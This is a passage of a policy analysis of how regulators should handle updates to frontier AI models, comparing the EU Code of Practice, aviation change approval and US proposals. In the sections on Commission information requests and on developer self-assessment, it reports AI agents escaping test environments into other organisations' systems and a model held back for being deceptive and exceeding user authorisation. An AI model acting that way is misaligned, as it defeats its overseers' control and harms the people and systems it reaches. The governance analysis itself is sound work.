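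Measure 8.1 of the Code influences who approves an update. It asks developers to divide responsibility for systemic risk among their management, their operational teams and a supervising body, such as a risk committee of the board. The executive who monitors the risks should not also run research or product development. A company could require that executive to agree before an update counts as confirmed, but the Code does not say who has to sign.

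Under Measure 7.7, a developer must give the AI Office the Model Report for a new model by the time the model goes on the market. For an updated model, the new report is due within five business days of confirmation, which can be after the release. Under the guidelines, a large upgrade can count as an update rather than a new model, so the later deadline may apply to some of the most important releases.

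The developer may also deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. The interim report contains the justification and the information on the wider risk landscape, but not necessarily the test results that support them.

The public sees less, because Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks, Model Reports and updates, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers may leave out commercially sensitive information and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards.

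### A worked example

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer released a model that can write text and code. The developer now wants to let the model operate a web browser by itself and use ten times as much computing power for difficult answers, without changing its weights. It plans to release the change on Tuesday 1 June.

The Code lists both parts of the plan as examples of changes that can undermine a Model Report. The developer originally argued that the model could describe a cyberattack but not carry one out. With a browser and more time to work, the model might be able to carry one out, so the developer concludes that it needs a new report and a full assessment. The developer does not need to notify the Commission again under Article 52, because it has done no further training.

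Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer starts its evaluations on Monday 3 May and finishes on Friday 28 May. Its risk committee accepts the results and confirms the updated report on Monday 31 May, and the change goes live on Tuesday 1 June. The table compares these dates with those of a British airline that wants to start long-haul flights, also on 1 June. It does not account for public holidays.

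| Date in 2027 | The developer | The airline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Has nothing to send | Last recommended day to apply to the CAA |
| 3 to 28 May | Tests the changed model, with external evaluators | Waits for the CAA's decision |
| 31 May | Confirms the updated Model Report | May still be waiting |
| 1 June | Releases the change | Starts the flights only if the CAA has approved them |
| 7 June | Last day to give the AI Office the report | |
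| 28 June | Last day if it uses the 15-day delay, having sent an interim report | |

The airline's regulator hears of the change 30 days before it takes effect, but the developer's may not hear until six days after. The last date assumes that the 15 days are added to the normal five. If they run from confirmation instead, the full report is due on 21 June. Either way, people will have been using the new version for weeks before the developer must give the AI Office the complete evidence.

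Another developer might reach a different conclusion about the same change. The Code requires developers to test a model as they expect people to use it, including with any tools they plan to add. A developer that had already planned the browser in March, and tested the model then with a browser and extra computing power, could reasonably decide that its original argument still holds and release the change on 1 June without a new assessment.

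The AI Office would then probably find out through the six-monthly update, due by 1 September. The developer could not skip that update by claiming that nothing had changed, since the model can now operate a browser. It could skip the update if it were about to replace the model with a more capable one. It would then have to send a report on the new model instead, but the AI Office might never receive a separate account of the browser capability.

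The change might also affect the framework, because materially changed capabilities are one of the grounds for reassessing it. However, the Code does not require the developer to finish the reassessment before the release. If the developer found in July that its risk tiers did not account for models that can operate a browser, it would update the framework then and send it to the AI Office within five business days.

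### What the Commission can do afterwards

The AI Office has some powers to act on what it reads. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

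The provider also faces fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the EU's postponement of its rules on high-risk AI systems does not directly affect the AI Office's powers.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office can use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. In the worked example, an official unconvinced by the new report on 7 June might ask for the underlying test results, then for access to the model, and only then for a restriction. The browser would remain available in the meantime unless the developer switched it off.

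A developer can show the AI Office its plans earlier. The Commission has been receiving information and holding such discussions since 2025, so officials may know about an important update well before the report on it arrives. But this early disclosure is voluntary, and neither silence nor disapproval from the AI Office legally delays the release.

### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its formal powers in late August 2026, more likely on the 24th than the 29th. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives the earlier date, and a legal commentary on Mondaq gives the later one. However, 29 August was a Saturday, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already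 been sent requests.

Some of the requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The requests were preliminary steps that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

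The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said a request sent on 6 November asked how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

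None of these accounts mentions a question about a model update, a revised Model Report or a changed framework. The questions about monitoring come closest, because monitoring is one way a developer discovers that its report is out of date. Serious incidents are also a ground for updating a report, but the accounts do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic updated theirs.

The incidents have also raised the question of when the rules start to apply. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that it does not apply during testing, but argued that it does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

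The deadline in Measure 7.6 applies when a developer makes a change available on the market. A developer that tries out an upgraded version inside the company has no such deadline. Under the Commission's definition, though, the upgraded version is the same model, and the developer must still assess that model's risks throughout its life.

### California and New York

Two American states regulate changes to frontier models, and both rely on publication. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

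Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The statute does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report.

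In the worked example, a Californian developer's duty to report would depend on its own definition. If the definition covered new tools or more computing power per answer, the developer would have to publish a report by 1 June, six days before the AI Office's deadline. If it covered only new weights, the developer would not have to publish anything, though anyone could read the definition and criticise it.

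SB 53 similarly requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material modification, to publish the new version with a justification. The Code allows only five business days and requires the developer to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Under SB 53, the public sees the justification, but the developer may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security.

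New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to bring it close to the Californian law, and its requirements for substantially modified models and changed frameworks are much the same. Neither state requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a modified model or adopting a new framework.

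## The case for approval before significant model changes are released

Some American politicians, campaigners and scientists want the government, or testers independent of the company, to examine the most dangerous AI models before anyone uses them. Most are thinking of a model's first release. The argument for also examining later changes is that nobody can undo or compensate for some of the harms, that a developer that gains from a release should not be the only judge of it, and that approval of a first version means little if the developer can then change it freely.

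### Harms that nobody can pay for

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A columnist in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, argues that the state grants this privilege on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. Victims of a chemical plant explosion, for example, can turn to insurers and compensation funds. These arrangements assume that the harm "can be paid for after the fact", which is not true of an existential catastrophe. The columnist concludes that governments have to act beforehand, through licensing, independent testing and the legal power to halt an activity.

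An update can cause this kind of harm as easily as a new model can. Suppose an update makes a model good enough to help somebody design a dangerous virus. The European Commission could ask for a recall and fine the developer, and the developer could restore the old version within hours, but anyone who had already obtained instructions from the model would keep them. If the developer had published the new weights, it could not recall the model either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in regulation, along with safety evidence before release and a power to stop.

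This argument covers only changes that could plausibly lead to irreversible harm, so a developer would not need approval to make a model's answers shorter or friendlier. It also doesn't establish who should do the checking. The Code already requires developers to assess materially changed models before release, and a thorough assessment by the developer would also come before the harm.

### The developer as judge

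Supporters of approval do not trust developers to make that assessment alone. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen told the leaders of the US Senate that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on the safety of their products, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). The coalition wants the government to set binding standards and independent evaluators to examine models before deployment, including deployment inside the company.

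ARI makes a similar objection to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. Under the bill, a developer would do its own cost-benefit analysis to decide whether releasing a high-risk model is acceptable. ARI questions whether companies with such a strong incentive to release should make that decision.

The incentive to release quickly is partly financial. According to the Common Dreams columnist, Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. Its draft prospectus reportedly describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches as inherent to staying at the frontier. Launch delays are costly for a company in that position, even when its own safety researchers recommend them.

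Developers sometimes act against this incentive. According to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, OpenAI held back a new model in autumn 2026 after tests found that it was deceptive and went beyond what users had authorised. Supporters of approval can answer that no rule required OpenAI to wait, and that a competitor with the same test results might have released the model. Outsiders also cannot tell from this one decision whether OpenAI judged its other releases correctly.

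Lorica (2026), who describes himself as cautious about new rules, still thinks that relying on developers to grade their own work "isn't sufficient". In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, he favours independent evaluators with real access to the companies, because he expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand the models. Developers' conflict of interest is a reason to have an outside judge, who could be an official or a private tester. A government regulator has the stronger claim to that role if the judge must also be able to forbid the release.

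### Why one approval is not enough

Suppose a regulator approves a model that can only write text, and three months later the developer lets it operate a web browser. The approval still stands, but nobody outside the company has examined the version people are now using. The same problem arises when an airline's operations grow beyond those its regulator assessed when certifying it.

A developer could exploit such a gap by submitting a cautious version with strict filters and few tools, then loosening the filters and adding tools after approval. Even a developer with no such plan would move away from the approved version, because it improves its models all the time.

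The effect of an approval requirement would depend on how the law defined a new model. If a law required approval only for new models and used the Commission's definition of a model, a developer could sell years of upgrades under a single approval, as long as it built them all on one pre-training run. A law based on product names would also leave a gap, because a developer could change a model substantially without renaming it.

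Libnanews' *AI* similarly concludes, in an article on proposals for testing, that a useful test has to establish which version the testers examined and under what conditions, because a software agent can do things that a model that only produces text cannot. If an approval applies to one version under stated conditions, a significant change to the version or the conditions should reopen the approval.

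### Who proposes what

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill based on this idea, the American AI Security Act, with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before their initial release or "deployment following substantial modifications". They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

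New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* instead describes the trigger as the release of "new versions". A new version may contain only trivial changes, and a developer may make a substantial modification without changing the version number. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations. If the browser in the earlier example counted as a substantial modification, the developer would have to give the NSA access by about 2 May to add it on 1 June as planned.

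In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, Gottheimer says he wants the government to test new models before release and tell developers "This is OK" or "Make these changes". However, his bill would not strictly require prior approval. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but it could release the model without them if the government missed its deadline.

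President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is much weaker. MeriTalk reports that it provides for a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did pioneering work in modern AI, would go further than Gottheimer. On a podcast in October 2026, he compared AI models with drugs, which companies may not sell in the United States until they convince the Food and Drug Administration. He put the cost of this process at about $1 billion and said it "seems like the very least we should have for AI". In Financial Express' account, *Same as pharma*, an outside regulator would assess the risks before a powerful system reaches the public, so the company would no longer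 be the main judge. Libnanews reports that in November Hinton also proposed an international authority modelled on drug control, to which companies would submit evidence on expected benefits and possible damage. His quoted remarks are about putting products on the market and do not mention updates to models already approved.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an AI framework on 7 October. MeriTalk reports that under her plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that developers meet federal safeguards "before releasing covered models". MeriTalk does not say whether the plan covers modified models or whether a failed audit would block a release. Government and independent experts would also test models continuously,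 which could reveal a dangerous update, though perhaps only after its release.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has sought approval rules since at least 2024. That year it recommended to the Senate that the most advanced systems be licensed, with the burden of proof on the developer, and that independent auditors have the authority to prohibit a release. Hamza Chaudhry presented the institute's newer proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. According to the institute's summary, the act would require independent safety testing before AI systems "are used or deployed" and ban the most dangerous ones. The summary does not mention modified models. "Used or deployed" might cover them, but it could equally mean a single test before first use.

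Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed something closer to an air operator certificate. Her National AI Charter Act, a framework not yet introduced as a bill, would require every AI company to have a public charter. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The government would renew each charter every ten years, which is too seldom to catch changes to models.

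Another plan, the unsigned policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), does not mention updates. It would place federal examiners inside the leading companies to review safeguards during model development. It would require independent testing before deployment only for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work. The examiners would probably hear of many updates before release, but the paper gives them no explicit power to stop one.

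Senate negotiators have also considered a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for legislation on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

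### What the regulator would approve against

When a British airline applies to change its operation, the CAA checks whether it will still comply with detailed rules, such as those on training and management. An official assessing a changed AI model would have no rules with comparable authority to check it against.

Some people who want much stricter oversight acknowledge that there is no agreed scale for when an AI model becomes dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* says there is "no common measuring stick." By contrast, regulators sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with required safeguards. The paper concludes that "nothing else works" without such standards, because regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them.

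The same gap exists in Britain. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, offers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but adds that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, points out in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that the capability measures needed to block models are still in development. Desai argues that nobody can enforce a threshold until those measures exist.

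One response is to write the standards first. Cantwell would give that job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the unsigned framework, several federal agencies would publish hazard levels within six months, which looks optimistic while testers are still working out what good practice is. Until the standards were ready, a regulator could hold each developer to its own safety framework, but then the companies would still be writing the rules. Or the regulator could rely on its own judgement, as the NSA largely would under Gottheimer's bill, but its decisions would be harder for developers to predict and for courts to review.

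The lack of agreed standards is a poor argument for leaving the decision to developers, who have to judge their models without them too. Congress also regulated nuclear power without waiting for long experience. As the columnist in Common Dreams notes, it required private companies to have a federal licence when it opened the industry to them in 1954.

Changes may be easier to judge than first releases. Under CASA's general safety test, an Australian operator compares the new arrangement with the old one. An AI regulator could similarly ask whether an updated model is better at planning cyberattacks than the version it replaces, and whether its safeguards are as strong. Officials can often make that comparison even if they cannot say how much danger is acceptable overall.

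But comparing a new version with the old one is useful only if somebody has already found the old one acceptable. AI models have no initial certificate. If a law required approval only for changes, a developer would need approval to add a browser to an old model but not to release a new model with a browser built in. Requiring approval for significant changes therefore makes sense only if first releases need approval too, at least for the most capable models.

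### Large firms and false assurance

Critics expect approval to protect the companies that already lead. The political newsletter amuse on X argues that compliance is largely a fixed cost. A firm with $5 billion in revenue can absorb a delay and keep scarce assessors on retainer, while a laboratory of 12 engineers may run out of money while it waits for approval. The newsletter also reports that Vice President JD Vance is uneasy that the leading companies are asking for rules. Desai suspects AI companies of wanting barriers "which they will define" to keep out cheaper Chinese competitors.

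The cost would be higher under a rule on changes, because a company would incur it again for each significant update. Supporters can reduce this burden by applying the rule to only a few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says there are currently about five frontier laboratories and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Gottheimer says his bill is not about "stopping AI or stifling innovation", and its 60-day limit would keep a small company from waiting indefinitely.

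But a threshold based on company size would create another gap. A small firm could take a powerful model that someone else has published, train it further for cyberattacks, and fall outside the rule. Supporters would have to base the threshold on what the modified model can do, and some small firms would then need approval.

The columnist in Common Dreams answers the wider fear that approval would end AI development by arguing that licensing "did not destroy the pharmaceutical, aviation, or nuclear industries" but made them safer. This is a fair answer, but it does not address the complaint about competition. If approving an AI model cost anything like the $1 billion Hinton quotes for a drug, few new companies could afford it. Jayapal would forbid a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, which addresses concentration more directly but would not make approval cheaper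 for new companies.

The other objection is that people may trust an approved model more than they should. Lorica gives the example of credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while being paid by the banks that sold them. The example applies mainly to testers paid by the developer. Gottheimer would avoid that conflict of interest by using the NSA, and he argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

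Government review can still give false assurance if it covers only part of the risk. The NSA would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks and weapons. If an update made a model more likely to deceive its users or escape its controls, the agency might clear it without testing for either, and customers might take the clearance to mean that the model was safe in general. Gottheimer is also backing a separate bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards for controlling AI agents.

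Several supporters would also keep the company liable, so that it could not use an approval to avoid responsibility. The columnist in Common Dreams wants directors to face personal liability if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings. Jayapal would require executives to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury.

Liability would not make up for an unfinished review. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed federal framework in which evaluators cannot block a release and developers may go ahead if the evaluation is late. It argues that such a check is only as strong as the agency's capacity. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA more power over releases but contains a similar exception for missed deadlines. If the NSA missed its deadline, a developer could truthfully tell customers that it had submitted its update for government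 review, even though the NSA had reached no conclusion.

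## The case for developer assessment with notice to the regulator

A developer that only has to notify the regulator cannot tell customers that the regulator has cleared its model. Under this arrangement, which the EU's Code uses, the developer alone is responsible if its assessment is wrong.

### Who knows the model

The developer starts out knowing much more about the model than the regulator does. It has the training data, earlier test results, versions of the model without safeguards, and staff who have worked on the model for months. An official who receives an application has to begin with whatever the developer sends.

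In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the more general argument that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated economic trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks of AI would take or how to test for them. Anthropic feared that early laws would impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers, so it supported disclosure laws instead.

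Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough. In the same essay he calls for mandatory third-party testing and government power to block or reverse releases, because recent models have shown that the cybersecurity risks are real. He still wants to limit that power to four specified risks and protect it from political favouritism, so he now sees the regulator's ignorance as a reason to draft the rules carefully.

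The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote mostly about what the AI Office lacks in their statement, published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025. They do not argue that developers know their models best. They wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also warned that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier".

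An office in that position would struggle to approve updates, but it would also struggle to read Model Reports critically. A staff shortage is easier to notice in an approval system, because developers complain about the queue, than in a notice system, where reports go unread and people outside the regulator may not find out.

Developers do not know everything that matters, either. In a June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation, which Khan (2026) analyses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI acknowledges that the US government has classified intelligence and expertise on weapons that no company can replicate. The developer knows more about what its model can do, but whether an update would help somebody build a biological weapon also depends on what the people trying to build one still cannot do, and the government may know more about that.

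### Frequent updates

The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Even that could be a lot of work for an approving authority. If ten companies each made one significant change a month, the authority would have 120 changes to review each year. At 20 business days per review, the time the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, this would take 2,400 business days, or about 11 full-time teams. The chairs also expected that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission raised it.

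A narrower definition of a significant change would reduce the load, but whoever writes it has to decide in advance which changes should wait for approval. Every harmless change that falls inside the definition would then be delayed by weeks. With a notice rule, the same mistake would only add some paperwork. Under the Code's recitals, which set out its principles, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

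Waiting for approval can also make people less safe. If a developer discovers that users can trick its model into planning cyberattacks, it should release a repaired version as soon as it has checked the repair. A rule requiring a regulator to approve every material change would keep the faulty version in use for longer. Legislators could exempt changes that only tighten safeguards. But a repair may involve further training, which can alter the model's behaviour in other ways, so somebody would have to decide whether the exemption applied.

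Some risks grow without any action by the developer. Users may combine a model with new software, or researchers may invent a test that reveals an ability earlier tests missed. A rule that requires approval only when the developer changes something would miss both cases. The Code's continuous duty to assess risks covers them, although a law could combine that duty with approval for deliberate changes.

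Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier models, not the models themselves. A model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, so they expect rules based on a model's technical characteristics to go out of date quickly. American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Such a law would avoid much of the difficulty because it would not depend on whether an upgrade counts as a new model. It could still require approval for some of the company's decisions, so the proposal only partly supports the case for notice.

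### One party to blame

If a regulator approves an update that later causes harm, the developer can say that it relied on the approval, and the officials have a reason to defend their decision. Under a notice rule, the developer alone makes the decision. The Code also makes that decision traceable by requiring the Model Report to describe how the developer decided to proceed and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. A developer may give a government a say in its releases but must then describe the process in its framework.

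Approval does not have to blur responsibility, since aviation authorities approve changes and still hold the airline responsible for safety. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends that complying with federal rules should not give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability under state law. Legislators could attach the same provision to an approval rule. Notice adds a practical incentive, because managers who know that nobody will check their work before release have more reason to check it themselves. That incentive is weakest where the harm would be too large for the company to pay for.

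### Government only in emergencies

A stricter version of this view would let the government intervene only in emergencies. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill among members of Congress. Under the draft, according to Business Today, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls.

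Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could halt it. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would periodically assess each company and its models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

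In the earlier example, the developer that adds a web browser to its model on 1 June would release the change based on its own assessment. If the next periodic evaluation came in September, the browser could be in use for three months before an outsider examined it. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a judge that disaster was imminent. A model that could disable a power grid might not meet that test if nobody was known to be planning an attack.

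The argument for such a high bar is that officials can misuse a power to block products. Anthropic's June proposal, on which the bill is based, lists several possible protections, such as requiring an agency to go to court and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic has had its own conflicts with the Trump administration, which, CNA reports, banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

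But the bill, as reported, is narrower than the June proposal. One option in that proposal would have let an agency seek fines or a ban on further releases if a developer had not published the required reports, or if an evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophe. Under the bill, the danger has to be imminent. The proposal also covered AI that speeds up the other risks by automating research, but the bill does not include this among its grounds for blocking a model.

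The June proposal also has a clearer rule on changes. A developer would publish a system card, a public report on a model's tests and behaviour, when it made a model generally available in either of two situations:

- The model is materially more capable, in one of the risk categories, than any the developer has deployed before.
- Its safeguards are materially weaker than those on an earlier model of comparable or greater ability.

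The second condition would catch a developer that loosened its filters without improving the model. But under the first, the comparison is with the developer's most capable model, so a developer that added a browser to one of its weaker models might not have to publish anything.

Critics attacked the bill as too weak. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The bill's ban on action by other agencies supports his argument, since the government suspended Anthropic's models in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but he too considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

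*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He says the aim is to let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. His description does not mention imminence, and a bill that matched it would be considerably stronger than the draft. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company would revise the text. In early November the bill was still a private draft and one of several competing proposals, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026).

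A regulator can use an emergency power only if it learns of the emergency. The reported terms of the bill include public reports and periodic evaluations, but no duty to notify the Commerce Department of each important change. The bill limits the government's powers and does not give it the information that the AI Office receives under the Code.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits companies to even less. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It is a single page and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments:

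- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees all of this.

None of the four mentions model updates or telling the government about them. Monitoring during deployment should in practice cover an updated model, but a company could keep that promise without assessing the update before release. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

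### How far aviation supports notice

Airlines make most of their changes without individual approval. Aviation authorities have decades of experience with a mature industry and still do not try to judge every change, so AI officials have little reason to try.

However, the CAA and CASA first approve the procedure an airline uses to make those changes, whereas an AI developer writes its own without needing approval. The aviation precedent therefore only partly supports the Code's approach.

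They can reply that aviation regulators know what a good procedure looks like, while methods of testing AI models are still changing. The Code's chairs wanted the Commission to review the chapter itself about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A regulator that approved a developer's procedure now might lock in a method that researchers will soon improve. This is a reason to let developers improve their procedures quickly, but it doesn't explain why they should be able to weaken them just as easily.

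### Who sets the terms

A developer that judges its own changes also decides much of what counts as a good result. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office enforces rules using definitions it has little power over. The Code names the stages at which developers must disclose something but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Many of these decisions depend on values, even though they look technical.

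One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. When a model refuses a dangerous task in a test, the tester cannot tell whether it was unable to do the task or only unwilling. OpenAI assumed the model was able and counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks and refuses another 40. It would score 70 by OpenAI's method, but 30 if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI chose the more cautious method, but Lena objects that nothing required it to present this as a choice.

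OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model, relying mainly on its underlying tendency to behave as intended. Martino Lena thinks better science would not settle whether that was acceptable. She also cites Anthropic, which did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Both decisions may have been made in good faith, but she does not want public safety to depend on that.

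The Code already gives the AI Office some protection. For example, an official could notice from the random test samples in a Model Report how the developer had counted refusals. Martino Lena accepts that the Code sometimes requires justification, but thinks it leaves too much room over what counts as adequate. An audit might not help much, since Khan points out that the annual audit in OpenAI's blueprint would test whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its public report is complete.

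Martino Lena's remedy fits within a notice system. The AI Office would publish a list of the points in a model's life at which developers have to make such judgements. Each developer would record its decision at each point and the principle behind it, and the office could then compare developers and question the outliers. She does not want officials to set the right answers because she thinks that is overly optimistic while the technology is changing so fast.

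Her list would be particularly useful for updates. If a developer counted refusals as successes in March and as failures in June, its updated model would look safer even if nothing else had changed. The AI Office could spot the switch by comparing the two entries and ask for an explanation, but under a pure notice rule the developer could release the update before answering.

### Notice that arrives late

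Under the Code, the AI Office may receive the report on an updated model only after people have started using it. Defenders of the Code can answer that the protection comes from the assessment, which the developer must finish before release, so a late report delays only the AI Office's review. That is true if the assessment is sound, but the AI Office uses the report to check its soundness.

The AI Office also gets information from independent evaluations and incident reports. Developers must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. They must report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and in a serious and irreversible disruption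 of critical infrastructure within two. These sources help officials correct mistakes, but they do not help with irreversible harm.

A better reply is that the developer could send the updated report to the regulator before release, since it has to be ready by then anyway. The Code's later delivery deadlines are a convenience for the developer, and the case for notice does not depend on them. OpenAI's blueprint goes further by having a government centre evaluate models before release, without the power to block them.

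Suppose the Code required developers to send the report ten business days before releasing a material change. In the browser example, the developer would confirm its report on 31 May and release the change on 14 June instead of 1 June. Officials could use the two weeks to ask for the test data and warn the developer if they found a mistake. The developer could still release the change despite a warning, but would have to defend that choice if something went wrong. If officials could also order it to wait, the arrangement would be selective review rather than notice.

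## The case for approving the change procedure and reviewing selected changes

Europe's air traffic service providers, which run control towers and radar centres, already follow change procedures that their authority has approved, and the authority reviews only selected changes. A similar system for AI could let officials stop a dangerous update before anyone used it, without making every harmless update wait for a full review.

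### How the air traffic system works

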